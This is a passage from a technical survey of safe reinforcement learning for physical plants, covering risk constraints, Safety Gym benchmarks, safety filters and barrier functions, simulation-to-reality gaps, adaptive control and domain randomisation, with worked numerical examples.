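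Constraining a risk measure such as CVaR takes more data and harder mathematics than constraining an expected cost. A typical batch of 30 episodes contains none of the worst 1%, and collecting 100 such episodes means running about 10,000. With expected costs and a small, fully known plant, J_R and J_C are both weighted sums of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so ordinary linear programming can find the best policy exactly. Kushwaha and colleagues note that CVaR constraints usually break this structure and need specialised algorithms.

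CVaR is still an average, though, and a limit on it still permits some violations.

### Limits on every state

For some hazards, even one violation is unacceptable. Kushwaha and colleagues give as examples excessive torque in a robot's joints, pressure in a chemical plant and voltage in a power grid.

In principle, a limit of d = 0 rules out all violations, because non-negative costs average zero only if they are all zero. But a Lagrangian method can't sensibly aim for that. Its update becomes λ = λ + ηJ_C, so the multiplier λ rises after every violation and never falls. The policy has to commit violations before λ can rise, and the penalty may eventually be so high that the safest choice is to do nothing.

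Another approach gives each state its own multiplier, which can be high when a tank is nearly full and zero when it is half empty. A second neural network learns these multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that oscillation is already a recognised problem with a single multiplier and that using a network makes it worse. Its method adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. This penalty takes effect immediately, whereas an ordinary multiplier has to build up first.

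These methods train the policy to respect the limit but can't force it to do so in operation. For limits that must hold at every step, designers usually add a separate component, such as a safety filter, that can overrule the policy. Schoellig and colleagues compare different learning methods by their guarantees for the closed loop of plant and controller. For model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the plant, they list "none intrinsic". They list constrained Markov decision processes under methods that do learn a model, as a source of *soft* constraints.

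### Violations during learning

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a widely used set of tests in which a simulated robot has to reach a place, press a button or push a box while avoiding obstacles and dangerous areas. Its 18 environments combine three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. Each episode has 1,000 steps, each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, and the limit in the experiments was 25 per episode.

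The table shows results averaged over all 18 environments, with three seeds each. All figures are relative to unconstrained PPO. PPO and TRPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the budget | Cost over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
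| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

CPO failed to meet the budget in virtually every environment, which contradicted its earlier results, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge. They attribute the failures to approximation errors on harder tasks. They had also left out the learned safety margin. The Lagrangian methods came close to the budget by the end, but lost most of the reward. A robot can easily stay within a budget if it makes no progress on its task, and PPO with a multiplier earned no reward on average with the four-legged robot.

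The last column includes costs within the budget, so the 0.25 for PPO with a multiplier doesn't mean that a quarter of the excess remained. The budget was generous. The two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so an algorithm that met the budget exactly throughout would still have produced 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues see a basic limitation in methods that neither learn a model nor store past experience, because these methods have to keep producing unsafe experiences to learn from them.

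*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) presents RL-SGF, a method designed to keep every intermediate policy within its limit, so that an engineer can stop training at any time and use the latest policy. RL-SGF restricts how much of the remaining margin each update may use. In the first test, each update could use at most half. With that setting, if a policy is 4 below its limit, the next one must be at least 2 below, then at least 1, and so on, so the policy can approach the limit without crossing it.

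The proof requires a safe starting policy, known limits on how sharply the cost can change, and enough episodes before each update to estimate the cost accurately. The user chooses the chance of failure for each update, and these chances add up. To keep the total below 5% over 1,500 updates, each update can have at most about a 1 in 30,000 chance of failure.

They tested the method in simulation on a robot that had to reach a target among five obstacles. One version of the robot could move in any direction, and the other had to steer like a wheeled vehicle. The table gives the share of policies produced during training that met the constraint, averaged over five seeds.

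| Method | Moves in any direction | Has to steer |
|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, λ starts at 0 | 26.68% | 2.17% |
| Primal-dual, λ starts at 4 | 85.37% | 83.28% |
| CPO | 99.88% | 99.72% |
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | 99.83% |

The initial value of the multiplier λ greatly affected the primal-dual method's results. Mestres and colleagues explain that if λ starts below its final value, violations during training are inevitable. CPO was almost as safe as RL-SGF, with about one more unsafe policy per run of 1,500 updates in the first test. RL-SGF had a clearer advantage in reward, especially with the robot that had to steer. That robot also started from a random and usually unsafe policy, so some violations were unavoidable.

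However, a "safe" policy in this table is one whose *estimated average cost* is within the limit, which is a much weaker property than avoiding the obstacles. A figure of 99.96% safe policies therefore doesn't mean that 99.96% of episodes were free of collisions. Mestres and colleagues designed the cost so that, as γ approaches 1, meeting the constraint guarantees a collision-free episode with a probability of at least 1 − βT, where T is the number of steps and β is a setting they chose. In the first test, T was 50 and β was 0.01, so the guaranteed probability was only 50%. In the second, β was 0.05 and the formula gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. The robots may have collided far less often than these bounds allow.

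A policy can also behave differently after training. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight constrained algorithms on simulated industrial planning problems, such as scheduling power stations, running grid batteries and maintaining compressors. Each trained policy ran for ten evaluation episodes, again with a cost budget of 25.

The most reliable algorithm, TRPO with a multiplier, met the budget in five of the eight main test cases, and CPO did so in four. SAC met it in two cases with the basic multiplier update and in one with the PID version, so the extra control terms didn't help there. No algorithm met the budget in three cases, which involved blending liquids and scheduling a chemical plant, and the lowest cost for blending was 180. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that these problems are hard because a small change in an action can make a whole schedule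 impossible, which makes both the policy updates and the multiplier erratic.

They also compared the evaluation results with those from the end of training, and called a gap significant if it was larger than 100 in absolute terms and 30% in relative terms. In each of the five cases that some algorithm solved reasonably well, at least one algorithm had a significant gap in cost. One possible reason is that some algorithms learn from stored data from older policies, so their cost estimates don't match the current policy. Another is that a penalty may still be adjusting when training ends.

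The threshold for a significant gap is four times the budget, so the comparison could miss smaller gaps that matter. For example, a policy with a cost of 20 in training and 115 in evaluation would go from meeting the budget to incurring more than four times the budget, yet the gap would not count as significant.

Meeting the budget also didn't guarantee a useful policy. In the inventory problem, all eight algorithms had an evaluation cost of zero, but their rewards ranged from −14,387 to 7,599. A classical rule, which orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a set level, achieved a reward of 10,949. The best possible reward was 11,266.

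## Safety filters that correct a learned controller's actions

A *safety filter*, which can overrule the policy during operation, sits between the policy and the plant and repeats three steps:

1. Take the action that the policy proposes.
2. Predict where this action would take the plant, and check whether the plant could go on respecting its limits from there.
3. If it could, pass the action on unchanged. If not, send the nearest acceptable action instead or, in some designs, a fixed emergency action.

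The filter keeps the plant inside an *invariant set* because checking only the next state would not be enough, as the example of the car one metre from the kerb showed. From every state in an invariant set, at least one permitted action leads to another state in the set. The viability kernel is the largest invariant set that respects the limits, but most filters use a smaller one that is easier to find.

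Schoellig and colleagues point out that a filter of this kind is independent of the policy. The same check applies whether the network is well trained, half trained or random, so an engineer can analyse the filter and the plant without analysing the network's ten thousand weights. However, the filter has to predict what the plant will do, so it usually needs a plant model, which much of reinforcement learning tries to avoid.

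### Shields on a finite model

If the plant has a limited number of states, a computer can check all of them in advance. Suppose a tank holds up to 5 units of water. The pump adds one unit per step, and once started it runs for three steps. Customers unpredictably draw 0 or 1 unit per step. If the pump starts at level 3, the water stays within the tank's capacity for the first two steps. But if nobody draws any water, the third step raises the level to 6 and the tank overflows.

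A *shield* stops the policy from starting the pump when doing so would cause an overflow. To build the shield, a program works backwards from the overflow. Level 5 is unsafe with one step of pumping left, so level 4 is unsafe with two steps left, and level 3 with three. The resulting lookup table lets the policy start the pump only at level 2 or below.

Engineers write the rules for a shield in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements such as "the level never exceeds 5". *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron, 2025) describes a method that builds shields from such rules automatically. Agents with a shield learned better than agents without one. According to the review, the method's main drawback is that it needs prior knowledge of the plant to tell which actions are unsafe.

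The other difficulty is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The tank has 24 combinations of level and remaining pump steps, but a robot with ten state variables, each divided into 20 ranges, has about 10 trillion states. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, which does a similar backward calculation for continuous plants, finds close to the largest possible safe set, but it usually works on a grid, so the computation it needs also grows exponentially.

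### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* replaces the table with a formula. It gives each state x a margin h(x), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For a vehicle heading towards an obstacle at speed v, with brakes that can slow it by a metres per second every second, a suitable margin is

h = distance − v²/(2a).

The second term is the braking distance. At 10 m/s with a = 4 m/s², it is 12.5 m. If the obstacle is 20 m away, h is 7.5 m, the distance the vehicle can still travel at this speed before it has to brake as hard as it can.

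The filter accepts an action if the next state satisfies

h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x(k)).

Here γ is the largest share of the margin that one step may use. (It is not the discount factor.) Since no step may use more than the whole margin, h never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above.

At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the action u that minimises (u − u_proposed)² while meeting the condition. Suppose the vehicle is 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, the filter runs every 0.1 seconds, and the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². This would reduce h from 7.5 to 6.24. With γ = 0.2, h may fall to 6.0, so the filter allows the action. With γ = 0.1, h has to stay above 6.75, so the filter replaces the acceleration with braking at about 1 m/s². A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

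In this example, h is a valid barrier function because full braking always satisfies the condition. Each metre the vehicle covers while braking at 4 m/s² shortens its braking distance by a metre, so h stays the same. The plain distance to the obstacle would not be a valid barrier function, because at 10 m/s and 2 m from the obstacle, a filter with h = distance and γ = 0.1 would require braking at 160 m/s², forty times what the brakes can do.

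Schoellig and colleagues note that a valid h is generally difficult to construct for nonlinear plants, and that the resulting safe set usually covers only part of the largest possible one.

### Filters that keep a backup plan

At each step, a *predictive safety filter* searches for a plan of T actions that respects every limit and ends in a small terminal set, where a simple controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. Among such plans, it chooses one whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed action. This method needs no formula for a large safe set. For the vehicle, the terminal set could be all states in which it has stopped short of the obstacle.

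The filter applies the first action of the plan and searches again at the next step. If the model is exact, it can always find a plan, because the rest of the previous one still leads to the terminal set. The search requires a much larger calculation at every time step. For nonlinear plants, the optimisation problem is also non-convex, so a solver may miss the best plan.

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) combined a terminal set with a model learned from data. They planned with an interval around each predicted state and required the whole interval to stay within the limits. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a pole on a cart. The safety guarantee holds with high probability if the statistical model is reliable, so the method has the same difficulty as SafeOpt's confidence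 bounds.

*Model predictive shielding* takes less computation than searching for a plan, because the computer simulates only one fixed backup manoeuvre, such as full braking. If the backup would still keep the system safe after one more step under the learned policy, the policy keeps control. Otherwise the backup takes over.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) explains that this check can be too cautious because it assesses safety using the backup manoeuvre and doesn't account for what the policy is about to do. Suppose the policy is about to change lanes to pass a parked lorry, and the backup is to brake in a straight line. Model predictive shielding brakes about 12.5 m before the lorry, even if the lane change would have been safe.

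A related method called gatekeeper also simulates later switching times. It could let the policy complete the lane change and then brake on the clear road beyond. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the policy in control wherever model predictive shielding would, and possibly in more places. Any advantage depends on how far ahead the computer looks, and looking further ahead relies on more of the model's predictions.

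### A filter for the wrong road

The braking filter used an assumed deceleration of 4 m/s². On a wet surface that allows only 2 m/s², the braking distance from 10 m/s is 25 m instead of 12.5 m. At this speed, the filter therefore certifies distances between 12.5 and 25 m as safe, although the vehicle cannot stop within them.

With γ = 1, the filter steps in only when the margin runs out, at about 12.5 m. Despite full braking on the wet surface, the vehicle then hits the obstacle at 7 m/s. The optimisation has worked as intended, and the recorded margin is positive until the filter steps in. A smaller γ makes the filter step in sooner, but it doesn't correct the error in a.

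An error in the measured state has the same effect. If the speedometer reads 9 m/s when the vehicle is doing 10, the filter computes a braking distance of 10.1 m and is 2.4 m short even on a dry road. A delay of 0.2 seconds between the measurement and the brakes costs another 2 m. Actuator limits matter as well, since a worn brake that delivers half its rated force is no different from a wet road. (How plants change with age is a subject of its own.)

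The usual remedy is to design for the worst case. A filter designed for braking at 2 m/s² everywhere is safe on both surfaces, but 20 m from the obstacle it allows at most 8.9 m/s, when a dry road would permit 12.6 m/s. Schoellig and colleagues list robust versions of all the continuous methods. These versions treat model error as a disturbance of limited size, but someone still has to set the limit, and a high limit shrinks the safe set.

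### When no action is acceptable

Suppose a gust, a sensor error or a wet patch leaves the vehicle 10 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s. On the dry-road model, h is −2.5. With γ = 0.1, the condition requires h to rise to −2.25, but full braking only keeps it at −2.5. The optimisation problem therefore has no solution, so the software needs another rule for choosing the brake command.

One option is to pair the filter with a fallback controller. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots for a competitive game, uses a filter that spends a fixed number of steps searching for a safe action near the proposed one. If it finds none, a learned fallback policy takes over. This can happen even when a safe action exists, because the search may miss it.

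The other option is *slack*, which lets the filter relax the condition by an amount ε but adds a penalty. In *CAPSULE*, Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) use slack in a barrier filter for plants whose equations are unknown. They first trained an ensemble of neural networks on a million recorded transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. The filter then used the ensemble's predictions, with a margin for uncertainty, while a reinforcement learning policy trained online.

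Narava and colleagues compared CAPSULE with three constrained methods that limit expected cost, using simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit. Each method trained for a million steps with five seeds. CAPSULE had the fewest violations in all three environments, though it still had some, and it earned competitive reward. In one environment, a Lagrangian method earned more reward by breaking the limit far more often. They set the other methods' cost budgets to zero, which suits Lagrangian methods poorly. They did not test on hardware.

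The guarantee assumes that the learned model and its uncertainty estimates are right, and that the plant has a *control-affine* form, in which the action's effect on the next state is proportional to its size. Three details of the method weaken the guarantee further:

- The uncertainty margin averages the noise that each network predicts. Disagreement between the networks, which is the usual sign of missing data, doesn't enter the margin at all.
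- The printed formula subtracts the margin from the predicted state. This is cautious for a minimum height. For a maximum speed, with the obvious choice of h as the limit minus the speed, it lowers the predicted speed and makes the action look safer.
- The penalty on slack is kε². Narava and colleagues state that the slack is zero whenever a safe action exists, but a quadratic penalty makes small amounts of slack almost free. If the safe action needs a correction of 1 and k is 100, the optimiser corrects by 0.99 and takes the remaining 0.01 as slack.

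Schoellig and colleagues explain that a large enough penalty proportional to ε itself fixes the last problem, at least when the optimisation is convex, because the optimiser then uses slack only when the constraints can't be met without it.

To predict well near the limit, the filter needs states near the limit among its million recorded transitions, and a real machine would have had to run there without a filter to collect them. The need for such data is explicit in *FAITH* (2026), which learns its filter together with the policy and stores earlier unsafe and nearly unsafe transitions so that later training doesn't erase what the networks learned from them.

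### Safe exploration of a vehicle's cooling system

A barrier function can help even without a model of the dynamics when the plant is slow and has one setting to adjust. Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025) tuned the heat pump that cools the cabin of an electric vehicle in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*. The action was the target for *subcooling*, which is how many degrees the liquid refrigerant is cooled below its boiling point. More subcooling can raise the pump's efficiency, but it also raises the pressure after the compressor, which had a limit of 21 bar.

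The method limits the size of each step towards the pressure limit, rather than checking and replacing actions. It computes a barrier value that grows steeply as the pressure approaches the limit, and makes the size of the next step towards the limit inversely proportional to that value. It uses a Gaussian process model of the efficiency results to determine whether a step in that direction is worth taking.

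Garg and colleagues need no equations for the plant, but they assume that the pressure can be measured, that its limit is known and that the first setting is safe. They also assume that an existing controller keeps the system stable and that the pressure rises or falls steadily with the setting. Even under these assumptions, no theorem guarantees that the next step is small enough. A tuning constant sets the step size, and they warn that too large a value can cause a violation. The barrier value is an average taken after the system settles, so it may not reflect a brief pressure peak on the way to a new setting.

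In simulation, the search took 18 experiments of about five minutes each and settled on 23.7 °C without a violation. The best setting was 24 °C, and the limit was at 25 °C. Random exploration took 25 experiments and a search driven by uncertainty took 22, and both broke the limit. Violations were to be expected because both could pick any setting from 3 to 40 °C, and about 40% of that range was unsafe.

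The team then ran the method on a real vehicle on a test bench in a climate chamber, once with a limit of 21 bar and once with 19. Neither run broke its limit, and both came within 2% of the best efficiency. These runs tested the safety mechanism less than the simulation did. The best setting was 14.4 °C in both cases, and the nearest published pressure limit was at 21.2 °C, so the search had little reason to go near it. (The paper lists 21.2 °C as the critical setting for 21 bar and 25.3 °C for 19 bar. The two look swapped, since a stricter pressure limit should allow less subcooling.)

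### The cost of caution

A filter with a small safe set keeps the system safe but interferes with the learned controller. The backup manoeuvre largely determines the size of that set, and engineers usually choose a simple manoeuvre that they can analyse. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train the backup instead.

The PS2-RL method starts from a small region around an equilibrium in which a linear controller is provably safe. Reinforcement learning then trains a backup policy to reach that region as quickly as possible without breaking a limit. The backup policy itself needs no proof, because at every step the filter simulates it from the current state and checks the result. A poor backup policy only makes the safe set smaller. Finally, a second policy learns the actual task with the filter in place.

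Yun and colleagues tested PS2-RL on two simulated tasks in which perfect tracking is unsafe. In one, a vehicle must track a winding path that leaves its lane, and in the other, a quadrotor must track a vertical loop that goes through the ceiling. They trained each method with 10 seeds and ran 1,000 test episodes per seed.

| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
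|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian method | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| High fixed penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Barrier function filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

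The learned backup had roughly half the error of the hand-designed one. It could recover the quadrotor from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed backup, and most of the gain was near the ceiling, where it matters for the task. The filter took 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a powerful graphics processor.

The 100% figures are weaker evidence than they look. The guarantee assumes that the filter has the plant's exact equations, the plant has no random disturbances, and each episode starts in a state from which the backup works. The simulator met these assumptions, so a correct implementation could hardly have failed. The result mainly shows that the software does what the theorem requires. On the vehicle task, a policy trained only with a high penalty had no guarantee but was also safe in all 10,000 episodes. PS2-RL's main advantage over that policy is its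 much smaller error.

Model predictive shielding also has a safety proof, but it was safe in only 97.8% of the vehicle episodes, with excursions of up to 0.67 m. Yun and colleagues attribute this to the computer sampling and acting at intervals while the vehicle moves continuously. They have not tested PS2-RL on hardware and list uncertain plants as future work.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter prevents every violation and blocks only the actions it must, a policy trained with it can eventually perform as well as any safe policy, with no other safety term in training. The filters in the table do not meet the second condition because each blocks some safe actions, which further training cannot recover.

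### A policy that depends on its filter

An engineer can add a filter to a finished policy or train the policy with the filter already in place. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) found that the second approach eliminated violations during training, reduced the number of trials needed and made the final controller switch less rapidly between actions. A policy trained this way learns on the same combination of plant and filter that it will later control. When Yun and colleagues added their filter only after training, the quadrotor was just as safe but tracked its path 41–45% worse.

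A filter added only after training can also push a policy into situations it did not encounter in training. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) studied robot arms that had learned tasks from human demonstrations. A barrier filter often moved the arm off its usual path, and the policy had difficulty recovering. The paper's own filter keeps the arm on the planned path and only slows it down, which gave a 51% higher success rate in simulation. On a real robot, the policies completed about 80% of tasks with or without this filter. There were no violations with the filter, but without it the robot was in an unsafe state 56% of the time and broke a limit in every run.

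A policy trained with a filter may never learn to be safe by itself. If the filter catches every dangerous action, driving straight at an obstacle has no bad consequences. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) makes this objection and proposes penalising the policy for violations that would have occurred without the filter. When Yun and colleagues removed the filter from their trained quadrotor policy, no episode was safe.

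This dependence becomes a problem when the filter fails or when the robot has to run without one. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) wanted a humanoid robot to run without a filter because its limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own position make a filter hard to run. Their method uses a barrier filter only during training in simulation, and penalises the policy whenever the filter corrects it.

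The first test used a simulated point that moves around obstacles to a goal. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the point reached the goal without a collision.

| Training | Filter on during test | Filter off during test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When tested without a filter, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than a policy that had never had one. The penalty fixed most of this, seemingly with little help from the filter, because the difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is within the noise for 1,000 tests. Filtering during training helped more when Yang and colleagues randomly disturbed the point's motion. In that case, the success rates without a filter were 91.7% for the combined method and 87.6% for the penalty alone.

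Removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3% even in the undisturbed test, where the problem was easy and the model was perfectly known.

The proof in *CBF-RL* covers even less than this test. It shows that the margin h can fall only slightly below zero, by an amount that vanishes as the time step shrinks, but it assumes that the filter is running and that the robot is a point that reaches any commanded velocity instantly. A humanoid has mass and can trip, and the finished policy runs without the filter, so the proof does not apply to the robot in operation.

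Yang and colleagues also tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The policy, trained only in simulation, controlled the 12 leg joints 50 times a second. When given commands that would have taken it into an obstacle, the robot changed its speed and walked around. It also climbed outdoor stairs and 30 cm steps. On the 30 cm steps, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when it used a policy trained without the method. It could not see the stairs and relied on sensing its own joints and movements. The paper describes and pictures these runs but doesn't report the number of attempts or falls, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate to compare with the 7.3% in the simulated test.

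## Training in simulation and operating a plant that changes

The humanoid robot that climbed steps without a filter learned to do this entirely in simulation. Training in simulation moves the danger from exploration to the policy's first run on the real machine. The *simulation-to-reality gap* is the difference between the simulator's behaviour and the plant's. Training can't reveal this gap, because all the data come from the simulator. Training can also make the gap's consequences worse, because an optimiser selects whatever scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because of the simulator's errors.

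### A delay that the simulator leaves out

The simplified tank followed the equation x(k+1) = x(k) − K x(k), and its best gain was K = 1. Suppose that this equation is now the simulator, and that on the real tank each reading reaches the controller one step late:

x(k+1) = x(k) − K x(k−1).

To find when this loop is stable, suppose each step multiplies x by a number z. Then z² = z − K. For K above 1/4 the solutions are complex numbers of size √K, so the level oscillates and each step multiplies the size of the swings by √K. The loop is therefore stable only for K between 0 and 1. The simulator's best gain, K = 1, is exactly on the real tank's stability boundary, so an error that starts at 1 cm goes through 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and repeats forever.

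The table gives the sum of squared errors over 30 steps, as in the earlier example.

| K | 0.46 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, no delay | 1.41 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Real tank, one step of delay | 1.39 | 3.02 | 21 | about 990 |

In the simulator, gains of 0.8 and 1.2 are equally good, but on the real tank 0.8 is mediocre and 1.2 is unstable. The best gain for the real tank is about 0.46, which ranks last of the four in the simulator. Checking the stability margin in the simulator would not have helped much either, because the simulated loop is stable up to K = 2, so K = 1 appears to have a gain margin of two.

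An imperfect simulator is still useful if engineers treat its optimum as a guess. Stenger and colleagues describe several ways to combine a simulator with Bayesian optimisation on the hardware. The simulator can supply a starting setting for a cautious search, or its predictions can give the Gaussian process prior knowledge that real trials then correct. Engineers can also add a minimum stability margin as a constraint. On this tank, a minimum margin of a factor of four would have limited K to 0.5.

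### Adaptive controllers that were stable on paper

Control engineers met the same problem about 40 years ago with adaptive controllers, which adjust their own gains as the X-15's did. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several such designs were stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knew how many lags the plant had between command and response. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested the designs on plants with a little more lag than the designer had assumed.

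The modelled part of their plant was

dy/dt = −y + 2u,

where u is the command and y the output. The controller used u = k_r r + k_y y, where r is the desired value, and it adjusted both gains to make the plant imitate a faster one, dy/dt = −3y + 3r. For the modelled plant, the ideal gains are k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1, and any negative k_y is stable, however large. Rohrs and colleagues then added two hidden lags, each about 15 times faster than the modelled part. With these, the loop is unstable if k_y goes below about −17.

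In one simulation, the desired value oscillated at 16.1 radians per second, a frequency at which the full plant responds half a cycle late. Corrections therefore pushed the wrong way, and the loop became unstable within 20 seconds. Designers can avoid such commands, but the other failure is harder to avoid. It occurred with a constant desired value and a small oscillation in the measured output, of the kind that electrical hum might cause. The output seemed to settle, but k_y kept drifting until the loop became unstable several minutes later.

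The drift comes from the rule for adjusting k_y, which changes k_y at a rate proportional to the error times the measured output. The oscillation appears in both factors, so their product contains its square, which never averages to zero. Halving the disturbance makes the drift take four times as long but doesn't stop it. To someone watching only the output, the controller would have looked steady until shortly before it failed.

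The 1983 version concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. In the journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) recommended using them only where a backup controller known to be stable, or another "safety net", could guarantee stability.

In a commentary printed after the paper, Karl Johan Åström offered a different explanation. A constant command provides enough information to determine only one number, but the controller was adjusting two gains. Many pairs of gains therefore fit the data equally well, and the disturbance pushed the gains along the line of such pairs. He proposed varying the command slowly and strongly enough to determine both gains, or switching the adaptation off when the data are uninformative. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that such variation helps but warned that the controller may still tolerate only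 an extremely small hidden lag or disturbance.

In a later reply, *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) prove that a fixed limit on the gain keeps all signals bounded for a class of hidden dynamics that includes Rohrs's, whatever the command. In the example above, a limit between −1 and −17 would allow the ideal gain and exclude the unstable ones. Choosing the limit requires some knowledge of the dynamics that the model leaves out, though much less than a full model. The theorem doesn't cover sensor disturbances, and a bounded signal may still exceed a safety limit.

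Despite the criticism, adaptive control became widely used in industry after researchers added modifications of this kind, according to a timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021). The underlying trade-off also arises with neural networks. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves that an adaptive controller remains stable if its model's error is below a threshold. A larger network may fit the plant better, but it may also lower that threshold, and the paper leaves open how the two effects balance.

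### Domain randomisation

Reinforcement learning has its own method for coping with an inaccurate simulator. *Domain randomisation* trains one policy on many slightly different simulated plants:

1. List the simulator's numbers that could be wrong.
2. Choose a range for each.
3. At the start of every episode, draw a new value for each number from its range.
4. Train the policy to earn the highest average reward over all these episodes.
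5. Run the finished policy on the real plant without further training.

For a walking robot, the list usually includes masses, friction, motor strength, delays and sensor noise. For the double tank it might look like this:

| Quantity | Original simulator | Range in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pump strength | 100% | 70–110% |
| Area of the drain hole | 100% | 80–100% |
| Delay | none | 0 or 1 step |
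| Constant sensor error | none | −1 to +1 cm |

The ranges should come from the plant. Testing the pump shows how much its strength varies, limescale can only shrink the hole, and suddenly changing the voltage shows how long the level takes to respond. A policy that also receives its recent actions and measurements can partly infer which plant it is controlling. It can't infer a constant sensor error if nothing else measures the level, so the best it can learn is to stay further from the limit.

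On the simplified tank, suppose that half the training episodes have no delay and half have a one-step delay. The gain with the lowest average cost is then about 0.54. Its cost is 1.27 without the delay and 1.44 with it, compared with 1.00 and 21 for the original K = 1. Randomising the delay during training therefore produces a controller that performs somewhat worse when there is no delay but works in both cases.

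If the real tank has a delay of three steps, however, the loop is stable only for K below 0.445. With K = 0.54, the swings grow by about 4% per step. With a delay of two steps, the limit is 0.618, so the same gain would be stable by luck. Training would not reveal the instability at three steps, because the policy performs well on every plant in the training range.

Randomising the wrong quantity gives no protection either. Suppose training randomises only the pump's strength, evenly between 80% and 120%, and leaves out the delay. The best gain is then about 0.99, almost the same as without randomisation. The policy has been trained on thousands of different simulated tanks, but none of them has the real tank's delay.

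Training also optimises an average, so rare conditions have little effect on the result. If only 1% of the episodes have the one-step delay, the best gain rises to about 0.85. The delayed tank is still stable at that gain, but its cost is more than 4. An engineer who cares most about the worst plants has to sample them more often or use an objective that gives them more weight.

The method can work on complicated machines when the range is right. Kaiser (2025) trained policies without any beam time and used them to tune a real particle accelerator (*Reinforcement Learning and Differentiable Simulations for Autonomous Tuning and Control*).

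### Learning from recorded data

Many plants have years of operating records, and learning from them requires no new trials. The records reflect how the real plant behaves, including its delays. *Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy from such records alone, and engineers can also use them to fit a model or correct a simulator. But the records show only what happened under the old controller.

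Suppose that a simplified tank without delay has always run with a gain of 0.5, and an engineer uses its logs to fit the model

x(k+1) = a x(k) + b u(k).

The command u was always −0.5x and the error halved at every step, so we can infer only that a − 0.5b = 0.5 from the logs. The true values are a = 1 and b = 1, but a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 fit every record equally well. Those values imply a weak pump, for which the best gain is a/b = 3. On the real tank, that gain doubles the error at every step.

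More years of such logs would not help, because the data determine only one number and the model needs two, as in Åström's explanation of the Rohrs example. Anderson (2005) explains more generally, in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, that a model identified from a plant is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so changing the controller based on that model may cause instability.

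Neural networks also overestimate some actions and underestimate others where there are no data, and an optimiser picks the overestimated ones. Offline methods therefore keep the new policy close to the recorded actions or reduce its predicted reward where data are scarce. This makes them safer but limits how much they can improve on the old controller. Small deliberate variations in the command would separate a from b in the example, but this would again require exploration on the real plant.

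### Wear, weather and repairs

Even a policy that suits the plant on its first day may not suit it a year later. How well a learning method adapts depends partly on how fast the plant changes and whether the change recurs. Wear and sensor drift usually build up over months, whereas a robot's load can change within a second. Seasonal changes in weather recur, so a controller that loses what it learned in summer while adapting to winter has to relearn it the next summer.

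Replacing a worn part can be more dangerous than leaving it in place if the controller has been tuned to the wear. Suppose the delayed tank's pump has lost half its strength, and an optimiser has compensated by raising K to 1.08. The effective gain is 0.54, and the tank works well. If a technician then installs a new pump, the effective gain rises to 1.08, above the limit of 1, even though the controller hasn't changed.

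If the controller can measure the cause of a change in the plant, such as a payload or the outdoor temperature, that measurement can be an extra input to the policy or the Gaussian process. Often nobody measures the cause, and the learning method can use only the plant's performance.

### Discounting and discarding old trials

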